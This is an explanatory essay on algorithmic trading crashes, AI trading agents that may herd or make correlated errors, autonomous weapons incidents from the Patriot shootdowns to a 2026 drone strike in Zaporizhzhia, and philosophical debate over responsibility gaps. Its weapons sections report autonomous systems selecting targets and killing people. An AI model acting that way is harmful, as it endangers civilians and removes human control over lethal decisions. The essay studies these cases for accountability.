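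Aldrich and colleagues tested that argument with the complete record of E-Mini orders, timed to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash at prices far from the market price, consistent with Sarao's method. But they found almost no relationship between order imbalances that far from the market price and later price changes. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data fitted the official explanation of a nervous market combined with a large, badly executed sale. They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

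The court's figures also suggest that Sarao had little effect on the crash. While his program was running, the price fell on average by a little more than one tick, the smallest possible price step, which for the E-Mini is a quarter of an index point. In the crash, the index fell by more than fifty points. He switched the program on 3,653 times, and a flash crash followed only once. On the day of the crash, he cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall. He may still have contributed. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs may have been searching for imbalances deep in the order book, and that such imbalances could have driven buyers away. The fairest conclusion is that Sarao helped to weaken a market that the sell program then overwhelmed, though his contribution was probably small.

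He nevertheless received the only serious penalties. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million and sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributed this leniency to his help in catching other cheats. The penalties were for deceiving other traders over several years, and would have been justified even if the crash had never happened.

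What ended the crash is also in some doubt. The regulators' staff credited the five-second pause, as did *The Flash Crash*, a separate study of high-frequency traders by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large share fund arrived later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and even if it is right, the pause may still have been necessary.

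### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. It used an order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the router's failure back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left its code on the servers. A counter made Power Peg stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg without it. In July 2012 the firm installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a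 second person to check the installation.

When trading opened on 1 August, the marker started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what the customer wanted. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

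The staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were not designed as alerts, and people did not usually read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router and did not appear on their monitoring screen. Technicians then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

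Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, which brought it "to the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within a year it had merged with another trading firm. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight was responsible for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

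Knight paid the $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC's order charged no individual. It is hard to say whom the SEC should have charged. The technician who missed a server made an ordinary mistake, and the people who left Power Peg in place in 2003 could not have known that someone would reuse its marker. The SEC mainly faulted Knight for missing procedures. It noted that the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. Knight had fixed that problem but had not asked whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

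### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, a person made the mistake, and most of the software worked as designed. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value. The order system then prepared to sell $444 billion of shares, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator (FCA's *Final Notice* (2024)).

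A price feed outage then hid the error. The system should have multiplied the number of units by the index price of about $7,684, but without the feed it multiplied by −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of that size. A window opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last window that showed the remaining total, about $196 billion.

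| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold by then | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only a small part of the order, largely because an execution algorithm was spreading the sale over the rest of the day. Even so, in fourteen minutes it sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes.

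The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trade. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff noticed the market falling, rang other trading desks, searched the newswires for the cause and answered clients' questions, but did not at first connect the fall to their own bank. The trader spotted the problem at 9:07 and cancelled at 9:10, after several attempts. A separate monitoring team emailed about the problem twenty minutes later.

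A cap on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup had introduced one on its New York desk in 2013 but had not extended it to London. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank also loosened a safeguard that suspended trading in a share if its price moved by 5 per cent. It raised the threshold to 15 per cent and did not review the change until after the accident.

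Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. Investors who sold during those minutes also lost money, though the FCA gives no total. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), this was the authority's first fine under its algorithmic trading rules. The two fines together exceeded Citigroup's trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the firm lost.

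### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Exchanges that offer cryptocurrency futures let customers hold positions worth far more than their deposits, and protect themselves by automatically closing positions that lose too much. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and holds bitcoin futures worth $10,000. A fall of 10 per cent would use up the deposit, so the exchange's software sells the position before then, perhaps after a fall of 9 per cent. This sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down a little further, which may trigger the next trader's liquidation. The feedback loop is shorter than the one in 2010, when trading volume drove the selling, because the falling price triggers these sales directly.

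On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions liquidated within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders, and said the true figure was probably higher. The traders had chosen their leverage and accepted the rule for automatic liquidation beforehand, but nobody decided when each position would close or that so many would close together.

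Some traders lost money even though they had bet correctly. When an exchange cannot find enough buyers for the positions it is liquidating, it may close profitable positions on the other side, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. A trader who owned one coin and had bet against another as a hedge could lose the hedge and be left exposed to a fall in the first coin. At Binance, the largest exchange, the price of a dollar-linked token called USDe fell to about 65 cents while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued USDe collateral at the price on its own market, so it liquidated customers who had posted the token as collateral. Binance later voluntarily paid about $283 million in compensation to users affected by this and similar price gaps. No regulator appears to have published a reconstruction as thorough as those of the earlier events, so it is uncertain how much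 of the market's fall came from forced selling and how much from the news.

### Whether AI traders have caused a crash

The programs in these four events followed rules that people had written. No known official inquiry has traced a crash or a comparable loss to a self-learning algorithm or to an agent built on a language model. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists several services on which language-model agents already manage real money, but these services are new. It also cites a survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting the models' failures, so some failures may have gone unrecorded.

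Officials worry mostly about many AI traders doing the same thing at once. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the SEC thirteen questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents. At about the same time, the Bank of England warned that such agents could set off a market meltdown. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, explains how this might happen. Money would flow to whichever trading model performed best, rivals would copy it or leave the market, and the variety of opinion that normally steadies prices would shrink. Hall called this an intuition about future systems and did not claim it was already happening.

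Experiments conflict on whether language models herd, meaning that they ignore their own information and follow others. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment in which each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier participants did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own hint 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a test in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their instructions, and simulated markets in which optimism spread among up to 1,000 agents and produced bubbles. The survey found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live trading.

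Part of the conflict comes from treating imitation and similarity as the same thing. Hansen and Lee tested whether a model copies others, but copies of one model can make the same mistake without observing each other, because they had the same training. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested for such shared mistakes in simulated markets by replacing the usual trading programs with language models of varying ability. It found that the models' errors, meaning trades that fail to bring a price back towards its proper value, were significantly correlated, and more so in the more capable models.

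When many traders estimate a share's value, the correlation between their errors matters more than the size of each error. Suppose 10,000 traders each misjudge the value by about a dollar. If their errors are independent, they nearly cancel, and the average is off by about one cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about 55 cents, and adding more traders hardly helps. If everyone switches to the same better model, it might halve each trader's error and still leave the market price further from the share's true value. So far this result comes from simulations, and real markets also contain people and older programs that might trade against the mistake.

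### One faulty program, or sound programs together

Knight's losses came from a broken program, and an engineer could have found the fault by inspecting one server. Citigroup's program worked properly but received an absurd instruction, which a single limit would have stopped. In both cases the harm started inside one firm, which could have prevented it alone.

The clearest example of losses without a software fault dates from August 2007, when many funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days. Their models picked shares by traits such as cheapness, and the returns on different traits had normally moved independently. On 6 August these returns began to move almost in unison. According to PanAgora's *Quant Meltdown 10 Years Later* (2018), an account by an investment firm that uses such models, funds around the world were reducing their holdings at the same time, some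 because they had borrowed too much and were forced to sell. Since the funds owned similar shares, each one's sales lowered the value of what the others held. Prices reached their lowest point on 10 August and then recovered. A fund that sold to reduce its debts as the market fell was being prudent, and an inspection of its software would have found no fault.

The sell program in the Flash Crash was flawed because it ignored price, but it had so large an effect only because of what other programs did with the contracts it sold. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which the chance of another such crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to investors who trade on a company's prospects. No single firm controls that ratio or can reliably observe it. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, where parts affect each other in ways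 that are hard to foresee and too quickly for anyone to step in.

This also limits the value of testing. A firm can run its program against a recording of last year's prices, but the recording does not react to the program's orders the way other firms' programs would. Protections that work against joint failures tend to apply to the whole market, like the five-second pause in Chicago, which did not depend on anyone knowing which program was at fault.

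Hall argued that "the buck stops with the manager" who deploys a complex trading model, even when the model does something unexpected. At Knight and Citigroup, that principle makes someone responsible, even if only the company. In August 2007, it makes the managers of many separate funds responsible, though each could show that their own program had worked as intended.

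## Weapons that select their own targets, and what they have done

Regulators used records to reconstruct the trading failures, but armies keep most records of that kind secret, and a munition that explodes destroys much of the evidence. Some of the fullest public accounts of a weapon system selecting the wrong target are still about the two aircraft that American Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. There is less evidence about newer weapons, and journalists have sometimes claimed more than it supports.

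### From sensor to strike

A weapon that selects its own targets has to detect an object, track it as it moves, classify it by type, and engage it by firing at it or diving into it.

| Step | Patriot battery | Drone with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar picks up an echo | Software marks part of the image as a possible object |
| Tracking | The computer joins successive echoes into a path with a height, speed and direction | Software follows the object from one frame to the next |
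| Classification | The computer compares the path and any identification signal with stored criteria | Software compares the object's appearance with what it learned from training pictures |
| Engagement | An operator fires, or in automatic mode the computer does | A pilot confirms the target, or the drone dives by itself |

The dispute is about the last two steps, where a machine decides instead of a person; few people object to machines doing the first two. In a 2021 statement reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained that an autonomous weapon works from a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, rather than a specific object its user has chosen.

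The Patriot system shows its crew the classification as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator must then authorise the launch unless the battery is in automatic mode. In either mode, an operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, who has more than 35 years' experience of the system as a US Army psychologist.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower in the sky, where there is far more friendly traffic and objects are easier to confuse with one another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that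 the Army came home trusting it far too much. In 1992 he warned against relying on the automatic mode, but his warning had no effect.

### A Tornado that matched the profile of a missile

The crew that shot down the RAF Tornado on 22 March 2003 was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on its screen. The crew had about a minute to act and fired within that time, hitting the aircraft 25 kilometres away, according to FlightGlobal.

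The profile that the Tornado matched was very broad because it was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the RAF's board of inquiry thought the profile should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The identification signal should have prevented the mistake. Coalition aircraft could answer a radar's query with an encrypted code, called Mode 4, or an unencrypted one, called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without a working signal. The board believed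 the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely, although equipment without power would presumably not have answered in that mode either.

Better communications would also have given the Patriot crew more information about nearby friendly aircraft, and the board thought this would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats and had little preparation for the threats specific to Iraq or for spotting false alarms.

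The board listed eight contributory factors. One was the Tornado's faulty equipment. The other seven were arrangements people had made before the aircraft appeared on the radar, such as the profile, the rules of engagement, the training and a return route that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. The published summary blames no individual and states that the Patriot crew complied with the rules for self-defence.

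### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, American commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to put their launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so the order had the effect of a command to fire. He either did not know about the mode or had forgotten it. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile at the end of the flight and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

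The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, died when the missile hit as he was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. His parachute turned up intact in a lake, and for ten days the Navy believed that he had ejected and was hiding or a prisoner (UPI, 2003).

Accounts of this shootdown differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the official finding that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an incoming missile. Hawley gave the same explanation ten years before he wrote about the false track. His later version is more detailed and explains why an interceptor would be flying towards an empty part of the sky. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. In both versions, the people involved believed they were dealing with a missile,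 and nobody decided to shoot at an aircraft.

An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. US Central Command published only a summary, which took more than 20 months to appear, according to news reports collected in the AI Incident Database. In it, the command said that soldiers had broken launch procedures but did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

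A reprimand for one officer seems to address only a small part of the responsibility, and there is a good case for looking further up the chain of command. Hawley studied both shootdowns for the Army, and his later paper *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and nobody included the warning in crew training. The Army also tended to place inexperienced people in key positions, and its own investigators considered the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

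The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without approval, even in self-defence. Approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so this more or less removed Patriot from the war. By then Iraq had no more missiles to fire at the areas Patriot protected, so the restriction did little harm, but in a longer missile campaign it could have led to deaths.

### Why rare targets produce false alarms

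Even a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if real targets are rare enough. Suppose a computer examines 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile, and classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It raises the alarm for 99 of the hostile tracks and 999 of the 99,900 friendly ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

In general, let *p* be the share of tracks that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile tracks that the computer recognises, and *e* the share of friendly tracks that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

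*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

When *p* is very small, *e* has to be very small too. In this example, the error rate on friendly tracks would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for even half the alarms to be real.

Targets were even rarer in Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The table applies the same 99 per cent accuracy to that ratio and to a hypothetical mass attack.

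| | Hostile | Friendly | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 99,900 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | about 9 | 410 | 2% |
| Mass missile attack | 50 | 50 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 99% |

Patriot's accuracy was far better than 99 per cent. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. The error rate per observation was probably lower still, because around 60 batteries could each observe many flights, which gave the system millions of chances to make a mistake. But American batteries carried out only eleven engagements in the war, and the two friendly aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of them.

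The last row of the table shows why the automatic mode was a reasonable design. In a mass attack, nearly every alarm is real, and stopping to check each one could let missiles through. The Defense Science Board likewise concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

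A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Another test that was right 99 per cent of the time would cut the 999 false alarms to about ten and lose only one of the 99 real ones. But the checks on the Tornado were not independent. The lack of an identification signal helped to produce the computer's classification, so the crew learned nothing new when they saw that the aircraft had not answered. People who have learned to trust the computer are not an independent check either.

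If 10 people in a town of 10,000 are fighters, software that is right 99 per cent of the time will flag about 10 fighters and 100 civilians. A commander can reduce the number of civilians flagged by changing where the weapon operates. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) that confining such a weapon to areas without civilians would almost entirely avoid the problem of telling them from fighters. This works only as long as there really are no civilians in the area.

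### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that flies at its target and explodes. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country, described a 2020 offensive by forces allied to the internationally recognised government. The panel wrote that retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

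The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Its use of "or" leaves unclear which weapon attacked whom, and a drone programmed to work without a link may still have one. The panel used "significant casualties" in the next paragraph to refer to Pantsir air-defence vehicles, but even a careful article in The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, took the phrase to mean Haftar's troops.

The panel focused mainly on who had supplied the drone. It listed the Kargu-2 as a Turkish breach of the embargo, identified on 27 May 2020, and supported the entry with one infographic. It gave no date for any attack by the drone.

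Several news outlets made much more of this. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but that the panel implied they probably had. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* suggested that the attacks might have taken place in March 2020, the month the government announced the offensive. Both articles hedged, but their headlines gave a stronger impression than the panel's text supported.

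The drone's maker, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, and its chief executive insisted that an operator has to press a button, the EurAsian Times reported. A Turkish official, Demir, also denied it, telling TurDef that the armed forces had a clear procedure for issuing the final order. These denials deserve some scepticism, because STM's own publicity, which The Verge quoted, described onboard learning algorithms that could respond to targets such as a vehicle or a person. A manufacturer has reason to advertise such a feature to buyers and to play it down when the UN is asking questions.

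The panel would have had great difficulty establishing whether the drones acted autonomously. It gathered most of its evidence remotely because of the war and the pandemic. According to the French site Theatrum Belli, it is doubtful that anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Rockets and howitzers were also used in the offensive, which makes it even harder to attribute a death to a drone. The Kargu-2 may well have been able to select people by itself in 2020, but there is no good evidence that it did.

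Nasu thinks the argument over the first death is misguided and would rather ask whether the drone could comply with the law. Haftar's soldiers were retreating. Some may have been wounded or trying to surrender, and the law forbids attacking such people. Software might detect that someone has dropped a rifle, but it could easily miss an internal injury or a wounded soldier who cannot let go of a weapon.

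The panel's list of arms transfers also includes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s that circles an area for up to nine hours and dives at any air-defence radar it detects. It has therefore selected its own targets for decades, but it attracted much less attention. Kallenborn's explanation is that a child walking down a street does not carry a powerful radar, but a camera-based system might mistake the child for a soldier. The kind of target a weapon is designed to detect can therefore matter more than whether it has a link to an operator.

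### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times reported the strike on 24 August, and the other accounts cited here draw largely on that article. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the strike caused the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system.

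People sent a Molniya, a small winged drone, to a particular petrol station. Once it arrived, its onboard software selected the station's propane tanks as the target, as Staples (2026) recounts in *The AI drone that killed on its own*. The drone missed the tanks, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people sheltering nearby. One of them was a 19-year-old student, according to Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026).

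The claim that software chose the tanks depends on what Ukrainian investigators found in the wreckage. They recovered a small Nvidia computer, which is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets (Ruberry 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The computer alone is weak evidence, since a drone that follows a target marked by its pilot also needs one. The lack of an antenna is stronger evidence, because a pilot cannot mark a target without a video link, but a drone without a link might also be flying to fixed coordinates.

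The strongest evidence that the drone chose its own target is its software. The makers had not encrypted it, so investigators could read the code for recognising objects, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Walla reports that the system had learned to recognise gas tanks and to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) reports that the investigators also examined wreckage from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

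These investigators work for one side in the war, so an examination by a neutral body would be more credible. But other specialists could check the physical evidence, a missing antenna and readable code, whereas the UN panel had nothing comparable for the Kargu-2.

If the account is right, people chose the city and the petrol station, and the machine chose which object there to hit. The three victims died because the drone missed, not because the software misidentified them as a target. A piloted drone can miss too, though a pilot with a working camera might have noticed people nearby and turned away. Nobody could do that here because the drone had no link. A direct hit on propane tanks could have killed more people than the miss did, and much of the danger came from the human decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

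In its 2021 statement, the ICRC observed that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, under close supervision and in places without civilians. It warned that armies were interested in using these weapons in cities and with less supervision. In the strike five years later, an army appears to have used one in this way.

### Other wars, and why so little is public

The same questions apply to Ukraine's weapons. The defence source who spoke to Janes said that most of the Hornet strikes on Russia in the summer of 2026 used AI guidance, but that does not establish whether a person or the munition chose each target. Each side can most easily examine wreckage that falls on territory it controls, so Ukrainian investigators are well placed to document what Russian drones do. They have little reason to publish the failures of Ukrainian drones, so a shortage of documented civilian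 deaths from those drones would be weak evidence that they are safe.

In Sudan and the Middle East, too, many of the forces at war fly attack drones. A crater or a video of a strike seldom shows whether a pilot or a program selected the target, so a civilian death in a drone strike does not prove that the weapon chose its own target. Weapons may also have chosen their own targets without any case being confirmed. Some of the public argument about the Middle East is about a different technology, software that recommends targets to officers.

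People can also be too quick to blame a machine. On 1 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which made the incident sound like a repeat of the Patriot accidents. Later reports, summarised by Air Data News, suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired all three missiles. In a similar case during the Iraq war, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy one.

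Governments have several reasons to keep the details secret. An enemy who knew a weapon's target profile could disguise vehicles from the weapon or build decoys to attract it. Publishing error rates could discourage buyers and alarm allies, and admitting that a machine chose the wrong target could expose a state to legal claims. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot remains classified. The Army's reports on the two shootdowns were also classified when Hawley wrote about them in 2007. Much of what the public knows about the Tornado shootdown comes from Britain, which lost the crew but did not operate the battery.

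As a result, the public learns about these weapons mostly when one fails and outsiders can examine it. Investigators learned what the Molniya was programmed to look for because its computer survived the crash and its makers had not encrypted the code, though they could easily do so in future.

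## The argument that no one can fairly be blamed

The published summary of the RAF's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado blames no individual. Some philosophers expect more outcomes like this as machines take over more decisions. They argue that learning machines will do serious wrongs for which nobody deserves blame. The argument is hard to assess without first separating several meanings of "responsible".

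### Five meanings of "responsible"

In one sense, whatever causes a harm is responsible for it, so a machine or a storm can be responsible. In this sense, the Patriot missile and the missing identification signal were both responsible for the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

Responsibility can also mean a duty to prevent harm. It was presumably someone's job to load the Mode 1 codes into the battery, and someone else's to plan a return route that took account of the Patriots. People have such duties before anything goes wrong, and can neglect them for years without an accident.

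The Patriot crew launched the missile, but they probably deserve little or no blame, because they followed the rules for self-defence and had about a minute to decide. A planner who knew that the route was dangerous and did nothing would deserve more.

People who deserve no blame may still owe an explanation. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, calls this answerability. The airmen's families could reasonably ask why the crew fired, and the crew could answer without admitting they had done anything wrong.

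Finally, someone may have a moral duty to pay for the damage, which Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, distinguishes from both blame and a legal duty to pay. The United States could owe the families compensation even if every American soldier acted properly, much as a guest who trips and breaks a vase usually offers to replace it.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known the relevant facts or been at fault for not knowing them. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. If she had ignored a rattle for a month, not knowing that the wheel was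 loose would not excuse her.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes how these conditions normally determine who is to blame for what a machine does. The manufacturer specifies how the device will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control and responsibility. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is to blame and society bears the loss, as when a Mars rover falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

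### Machines that keep learning

Matthias argues that learning machines weaken both conditions. The programmer of an ordinary program writes every instruction and can inspect it later, so an error in it is the programmer's error. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers, so its makers cannot read the rules it follows and have to infer them from test cases. A self-learning algorithm may also keep changing while it is in use, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Because it learns by trial and error, its designers have to allow some errors. The operator may also be unable to prevent them if the machine works too fast to follow or has information that the operator lacks.

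In one of Matthias's examples, a learning lift system in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a large sum. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to deserve blame, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks people will not give up these machines, so morality and the law will have to deal with the gap.

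In a footnote, he concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type if it did not properly advertise the dangers. Many later objections develop this thought. Somebody chose to install a machine that would sometimes cause a wait like this, even though the particular wait was unpredictable.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers are surrendering and has a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow's argument has four premises:

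1. Fighting a just war requires that there be someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmer cannot foresee what a sufficiently autonomous weapon will do, and so is not responsible.
3. The commander cannot control which targets it chooses, and so is not responsible.
4. Nobody can punish the machine, so it is not responsible either.

If there is no other candidate, nobody is responsible for the soldiers' deaths, and it is unethical to use such weapons.

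To support the second premise, Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He adds that if the makers told the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. Deborah Johnson objects that designers can choose whether to build a machine they cannot answer for. According to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), she holds that responsibility gaps arise only if designers let them, and that designers should take responsibility for what they create. Her point is fair about the decision to build the weapon, but it doesn't show that the designers could have foreseen this attack.

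Armies usually hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely inaccurate. But he thinks a weapon with its own reasons for acting is more like a subordinate, because the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.

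As for the machine, Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Someone could dismantle the aircraft or cut off its power, but the victims' relatives would hardly regard this as punishment. If a machine could suffer in a way that mattered morally, people would have to worry about its death as they do about a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it to war instead.

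Sparrow was writing about future weapons, and he thought those in use in 2007 were still comparable to artillery. His argument applies only weakly to some weapons in use now. If the investigators in Zaporizhzhia are right, people trained the Molniya to recognise gas tanks and then sent it to a petrol station. In that case, its makers and users wanted it to attack the tanks, even though no person selected them during the flight.

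### Whether the machine decides anything

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2018) argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Either the weapon is the physical product of many human decisions, and the people who made them are responsible, or it is a real agent, and it can be responsible itself and may have rights.

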